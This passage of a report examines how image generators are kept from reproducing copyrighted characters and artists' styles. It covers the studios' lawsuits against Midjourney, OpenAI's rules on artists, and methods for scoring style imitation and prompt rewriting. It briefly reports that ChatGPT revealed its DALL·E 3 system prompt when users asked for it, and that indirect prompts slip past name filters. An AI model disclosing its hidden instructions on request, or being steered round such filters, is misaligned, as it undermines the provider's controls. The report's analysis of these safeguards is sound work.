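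The test therefore checks whether a filter can apply a list of forbidden characters precisely, but it doesn't check compliance with copyright law, since Luffy and Patrick Star are copyrighted too. A filter that passed a lookalike prompt would also count as correct, even if indirect anchoring led the model to draw Doraemon.

Other researchers are still looking for remedies inside the model. *Erase but Preserve* (2026) replaces the part of the encoded prompt that refers to a character with a trained substitute, which lets the provider choose how much of the character to remove. The paper reports better removal and image quality than earlier methods, but a provider can use the technique only with access to the text encoder's output.

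Removing the films and cartoons from the training data may not solve the problem either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licenses, with no images from Marvel, Disney or Lucasfilm. The model still produced recognizable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man when prompted with names such as "Spider Man". The paper prints training images of these characters, presumably photographs of things like costumes and toys. A photographer can license a photograph of someone dressed as Spider-Man without owning any rights to the character. The paper shows selected pictures and does not report how often the model produces them.

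### The studios' lawsuits against Midjourney

In a case cited by He and colleagues, a Chinese court in 2024 held an image-generation service liable for pictures resembling Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The largest American case is against Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to its image generator. Disney and Universal sued the company in a federal court in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in September.

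Midjourney's existing filters are important to the argument in Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025). When a subscriber asked for violence or nudity, the studios say, the service refused with a message that began, "Sorry! The AI Moderator is unsure about this prompt." Its terms of service also said it would block some text inputs automatically. But according to the complaint, a simple request for Darth Vader or the Minions produced a high-quality picture of them.

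The studios use the filters as evidence that Midjourney could control what its service produced and chose not to do so for their characters. This matters for their claim of vicarious infringement, under which a company can be liable for its users' infringement if it can stop it and profits from it. The studios also argue that the infringement was willful, which can raise damages to $150,000 per work. They say they wrote to Midjourney before suing, and that it told Disney only that it was reviewing the letter and never replied to Universal.

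Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025) adds the allegation that Midjourney deliberately removed a safeguard from its video service. When the service launched in June 2025, it at first would not animate many pictures of Warner's characters. In August, Midjourney announced an improvement to its video moderation that would mean "fewer blocked jobs". If the allegation is right, Midjourney could recognize at least some of these characters, though the complaint doesn't establish whether it did so from the pictures or from the prompts behind them.

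Disney and Universal asked for a filter that rejects prompts requesting their characters and a screen for finished images, and they call both measures simple and readily available. That is fair for a name filter, which would have stopped most of the examples in Warner's complaint. But Warner also alleges that a generic prompt for a comic book superhero battle produced Superman, Batman and the Flash. A name filter would not catch that prompt, and rejecting it would also refuse users who wanted original heroes. Stopping those images would require an image check, a rewrite that gives the heroes a different look, or a change to the model. A nudity filter's success is also weak evidence that a character filter would work as well, since most prompt filters in Jin and colleagues' benchmark caught far fewer copyright cases than sexual ones.

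The complaints show that Midjourney could produce these characters, but not how often it did. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a magistrate judge declined to make the studios disclose the prompts they had tried that didn't produce the images in the complaint. A researcher would need those failed attempts to calculate a rate, but a court may not need them, because one infringing picture can be enough for liability.

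Midjourney argues that training on the studios' works is fair use, according to Cyprus Mail's *Warner Bros sues Midjourney over AI use of copyrighted characters* (2025). According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Midjourney also argues in its formal answer that its service only helps users create images by following their instructions, and that the studios could have used its takedown procedure for infringing images but didn't. The argument about following instructions fits a request for Darth Vader better than a request for an unnamed superhero, where the user didn't ask for Superman.

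The judge combined the two cases in November 2025. In July 2026, Midjourney asked him to dismiss the claim of contributory infringement (helping others infringe). It relied on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in mid-October.

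On September 29, 2026, the magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the images and videos, with captions, that it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The experts could count how often words such as "superhero" appeared in the captions of Superman pictures to test whether indirect anchoring explains the pictures in the complaint.

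## Artistic styles: what imitation means and how it is scored

Imitating an artist with an image generator can mean using the artist's name in a prompt, producing a picture in the artist's style, or copying a particular work. Each can happen without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, found that adding an artist's name to a prompt often changed the style little or not at all in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. The researchers suspect that the developers filtered the training data, and add that a description of the style might still work. An artist's style can also appear when the prompt doesn't name the artist, much as a prompt for a plumber can produce Mario.

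Copyright usually prohibits only the copying of a particular work, although a pastiche can infringe if it takes enough recognizable detail from particular paintings. Two of the rewriting methods for copyrighted material, *CopyJudge* and *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, score a picture by its similarity to one protected image. Because they test for copying, their results don't apply to the imitation of a style.

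Companies restrict more than the law requires partly because artists object. Su and colleagues examined a sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts and found that about a quarter named at least one artist. They note that some art-sharing sites ban such pictures because they may harm artists or be hard to tell from the originals. A provider can easily enforce a rule about names, but checking each picture against everything an artist has made would be difficult.

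### DALL·E 3 and the Picasso cat

ChatGPT seems to have had instructions to rewrite requests that named artists, in addition to the refusals and the blocklist for living artists that OpenAI announced for DALL·E 3 in 2023. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* prints the text that ChatGPT gave when users asked for its instructions. OpenAI never officially confirmed the text, but it was the same across accounts.

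The instructions covered any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, including dead ones such as Picasso and Frida Kahlo. ChatGPT had to replace the name with three adjectives for key aspects of the style, add an artistic movement or era, and mention the artist's main medium. It could name earlier artists, such as Van Gogh. If a prompt named a studio or a creative professional, ChatGPT had to describe the style instead, or delete the reference if it didn't know the name.

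OpenAI's pair of cat pictures shows the difficulty. Both prompts ask for a cat "with abstract features and bright, bold colors", but only the first includes the words "Picasso-inspired". The second prompt may still produce a Picasso-like cat, in which case removing the name hasn't removed the style, or it may produce some other colorful cat, in which case the user doesn't get what they asked for.

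Whether either cat counts as a failure depends on the provider's aim. If the provider only wants to keep names out of prompts, both cats are successes, and the Picasso-like one is better because it satisfies the user. Only the other cat is a success if the aim is to keep Picasso's style out of the pictures. ChatGPT's instructions called for the key aspects of the style, which fits the first aim better.

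A rewrite could also ask for a Cubist cat, which could give the user much of what they wanted without looking like Picasso's work in particular, since Georges Braque and others painted in the same movement. The second prompt in OpenAI's example doesn't test this. It mentions neither Cubism nor a medium, so it is closer to simple deletion than to the rewrite that ChatGPT's instructions called for. The card also prints only one picture for each prompt and doesn't score either for style, so the example can't show what the two prompts usually produce.

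### Studio Ghibli and OpenAI's later rule

OpenAI kept the refusal of requests for living artists' styles in the image generator it released in March 2025. In the system card, OpenAI called this a conservative approach for that version, while it learned how the creative community used the model. The card's section on artists doesn't mention a 100-year rule.

Within days, users were turning photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. ChatGPT refused some of these requests with a copyright warning and carried out others. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* suggested that the warnings might come from the language model's erratic behavior rather than from a deliberate restriction. The article also reported that OpenAI said it still blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio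 styles". eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, however, treated the living-artist rule as the end of the trend.

This was looser than the reported DALL·E 3 instructions, which also covered studios. Ghibli's style is also hard to separate from that of its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who is alive and, as eWeek points out, openly hostile to AI. Under OpenAI's rule, ChatGPT should refuse a request for Miyazaki's style but may accept one for Ghibli's. The two pictures could look much the same, so the rule restricts the names in a prompt more than the look of the image.

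OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) doesn't mention artists' styles, so it doesn't show whether the 2025 rule still applies.

### How researchers measure style

The most direct method is to use a classifier to identify which artist's style a picture resembles. Some studies, such as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), use a classifier trained on art, and others use a vision-language model. Sakurai and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether an image matched a named artist's style, considering brushwork, palette, composition and texture, and told it to answer "no" if uncertain. Yes-or-no verdicts are easy to count, but they don't distinguish a faint resemblance from a close imitation.

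A style-similarity embedding gives a graded score. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as colors, brushstrokes, composition and perspective. The researchers trained a network on 511,921 images with 3,840 style tags, most of which name artists, movements or media. The network learns to give similar vectors to images that share a tag and dissimilar vectors to images that don't. It also learns to give similar vectors to an image and its flipped or rotated copy. The researchers left out the blurring and color changes that other training methods use, because these alter the style.

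If $f$ is the network and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are an artist's real works, the artist $a$ gets an average vector $p_a$, and a generated picture $x$ gets the score $s$:

$$p_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i), \qquad s(x, a) = f(x) \cdot p_a$$

After inspecting pictures for 96 artists, Somepalli and colleagues suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. A rewritten prompt that keeps the movement but loses the artist's own style could easily produce an image that scores in the wide range between them.

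The network is good but far from reliable. For paintings by 1,119 artists, the closest match it found was by the right artist 64.6% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. It mostly confused artists within the same movement, such as Picasso with Braque, and Monet with fellow Impressionists Sisley and Loiseau. A high score for Picasso may therefore mean only that a picture is Cubist, not that it imitates Picasso in particular, and a provider might care about that difference.

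Subject matter also affects the results. Somepalli and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and looked for the most similar real image to each. When the prompt asked only for a painting in an artist's style, the match carried the right artist's name 24.5% of the time. When the prompt also asked for a dog, this fell to 4.9%. Some of the drop may come from the image model, which may be unable to produce a dog in the style of an artist who painted only landscapes. Whatever the cause, a low score on an unusual subject is weak evidence that a safeguard worked.

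LPIPS, a perceptual distance, uses the features of an image-recognition network to measure how different two pictures look. Identical pictures have a distance of zero. Sakurai and colleagues compare each picture with the one the undefended model makes from the same seed. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compares each picture with the artist's real work. *ForceForget* (2026) subtracts the distance for artists the method should leave alone from the distance for the artist it should remove, so a method can't score well just by changing everything. But LPIPS doesn't separate style from other differences, so moving a cat to the other side of the canvas raises the distance even if the style stays the same.

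Human judgment is a check on all of these measures, but its value depends on what people are asked. In *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), 30 people matched pictures to one of five artists: Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol or Caravaggio. They recognized Van Gogh's style in 83.7% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made without a safeguard, and in 25.9% of those made with the paper's own method for removing the style. Guessing would give 20%. The results agreed with those of a GPT-4o-based judge.

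People did much worse when the choices were less obvious. Somepalli and colleagues asked 30 people without special training which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth, and all but one of the automatic methods did better than they did. Telling five very different, famous painters apart is much easier than telling one living illustrator from another, so good agreement on the first task doesn't validate a judge for the second.

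### Test sets built for altered models

Most tests of style removal come from research on making a model forget a concept. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) is a collection of stylized images labeled by style and object, with one classifier for style and another for object. A researcher can remove a style from a model, then check whether the style is gone and whether the model still draws the right object.

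Other papers use lists of names, and a common one has the same five classical artists as the human test above and five modern entries: Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the manga series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. According to *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which concentrates on Van Gogh and McKernan, the list contains styles that Stable Diffusion reproduces faithfully. Su and colleagues' collection is much larger, with 1.95 million images for 110 artists that Stable Diffusion users often name. They put different artists' names into the same prompts, which helps separate the effect of the name from that of the subject.

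These tests suit altered models better than rewriters because their prompts usually contain the artist's name. A prompt with "Van Gogh" in it is hard for an altered model, which still receives the name and has to produce something else. A rewriter can delete the name, so the harder prompts for it are those that describe the style or mention a famous painting, and the tests include few of these.

The scores for other artists also mean something different for a rewriter than for a model that has had a style removed. If removing Van Gogh's style from a model makes its imitations of Picasso worse, the cause is usually that the two styles share weights. A rewriter doesn't change the weights, so if the imitations of Picasso get worse, it edited a prompt it should have left alone.

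LPIPS is also less informative, because rewriting the prompt can rearrange the whole picture even with the same seed, which raises the distance whether or not the style has changed.

### The evidence on rewriting

Few published tests of black-box rewriting cover artistic styles. The main black-box rewriters were built to remove other things, and some deliberately preserve style. Lee and colleagues, for example, tell SPOT's language model to keep the style unchanged, and none of their test sets deals with artists.

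Sakurai and colleagues did test rewriting on styles, as a comparison for their own method. GPT-4o-mini rewrote prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the same five classical artists as targets. It was told to make the smallest possible edits and to leave prompts unchanged if they contained no request for the prohibited content. The table gives the share of pictures in which the judge recognized the style named in the original prompt, and the LPIPS distance from the undefended model's pictures. Rewriting is the only method in the table that works with black-box access.

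| Method | Target artist recognized | Other artists recognized | LPIPS, target artist | LPIPS, other artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 57.8% | 57.8% | – | – |
| Rewriting | 18.6% | 46.8% | 0.425 | 0.129 |
| SAFREE | 47.4% | 45.4% | 0.474 | 0.454 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum setting | 3.0% | 23.5% | 0.614 | 0.535 |
| Sakurai and colleagues' method, high setting | 9.6% | 49.1% | 0.467 | 0.103 |

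With the same language model, rewriting removed about two-thirds of the recognizable style imitations and about nine-tenths of the recognizable characters. LPIPS, which measures perceptual distance, is a poor substitute for a measure of style. SAFREE, which intervenes during denoising, changed the target pictures more than rewriting did by that measure, yet it left the style recognizable two and a half times as often.

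The rewriter also altered prompts for other artists, which it should have returned unchanged. The recognition rate for these artists fell by 11 percentage points from 57.8%. With unchanged prompts, the rate would have stayed the same and LPIPS would have been zero.

The 18.6% is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini was both the rewriter and the judge, and it may classify any dark portrait as Caravaggio's style. A control with unrelated pictures would show how often that happens. The rewriter's instructions also didn't include replacing the artist's name with a description of the style, as ChatGPT's reportedly did. A description would probably keep more of the style in the picture.

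All five artists are dead, so OpenAI's 2025 rule would not have covered any of them. The test also didn't measure whether the pictures kept their subjects. For the target artist, a lower CLIP score counted as better, but losing the subject also lowers the score.

### What a better test would need

A test of style rewriting should include living artists, because they are the ones the rules protect and because rewriting may affect them differently. The word "Cubist" describes much of Picasso's style, but many living illustrators have no such label. If a language model hasn't learned what their work looks like, it can only guess at a description or delete the name. The test also needs artists whose names the image model responds to, because otherwise a rewriter would get a perfect score without doing anything. Somepalli and colleagues found almost no trace of Greg Rutkowski's style in Stable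 Diffusion 2.1's pictures, and later learned that the developer had left his work out of the training data.

Some test prompts should describe a style without naming an artist, and others should ask only for the general movement, which a good rewriter would leave unchanged. Tests should also account for prompt length, because Su and colleagues found that on SDXL, removing the artist's name changed the picture much less in long, detailed prompts than in short ones. Adding detail may therefore weaken a style by accident, so a test should compare the rewriter with one that adds the same amount of detail but keeps the name.

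One way to score the result is to calculate how much of the style survives. Let $s_{\text{name}}$ be the average style similarity of pictures from the original prompt, $s_{\text{plain}}$ the average when the prompt gives only the subject, and $s_{\text{rewrite}}$ the average after rewriting. The surviving share is

$$k = \frac{s_{\text{rewrite}} - s_{\text{plain}}}{s_{\text{name}} - s_{\text{plain}}}$$

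Suppose the Picasso-inspired cat scores 0.80, a plain cat 0.40 and the cat with abstract features 0.70. Then $k$ is 0.75, so three-quarters of the name's effect remains. We can't calculate $k$ for OpenAI's example because it has no plain cat. The formula also fails when the name hardly changes the picture, because the denominator is close to zero.

The subject needs its own score, which could come from yes-or-no questions about the cat and its colors that don't mention the artist. *Beyond Starry Night* (2026), which aims to make pictures more like Van Gogh's, uses an evaluator that rates style authenticity, brushwork and palette from 1 to 5, and separately rates how well the picture preserves the user's intent. The researchers want both ratings to be high, but a provider that wants to keep an artist's style out of its pictures would look for a low style rating and a high intent rating. For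 that purpose, the intent rating would have to ignore any request for the artist's style.
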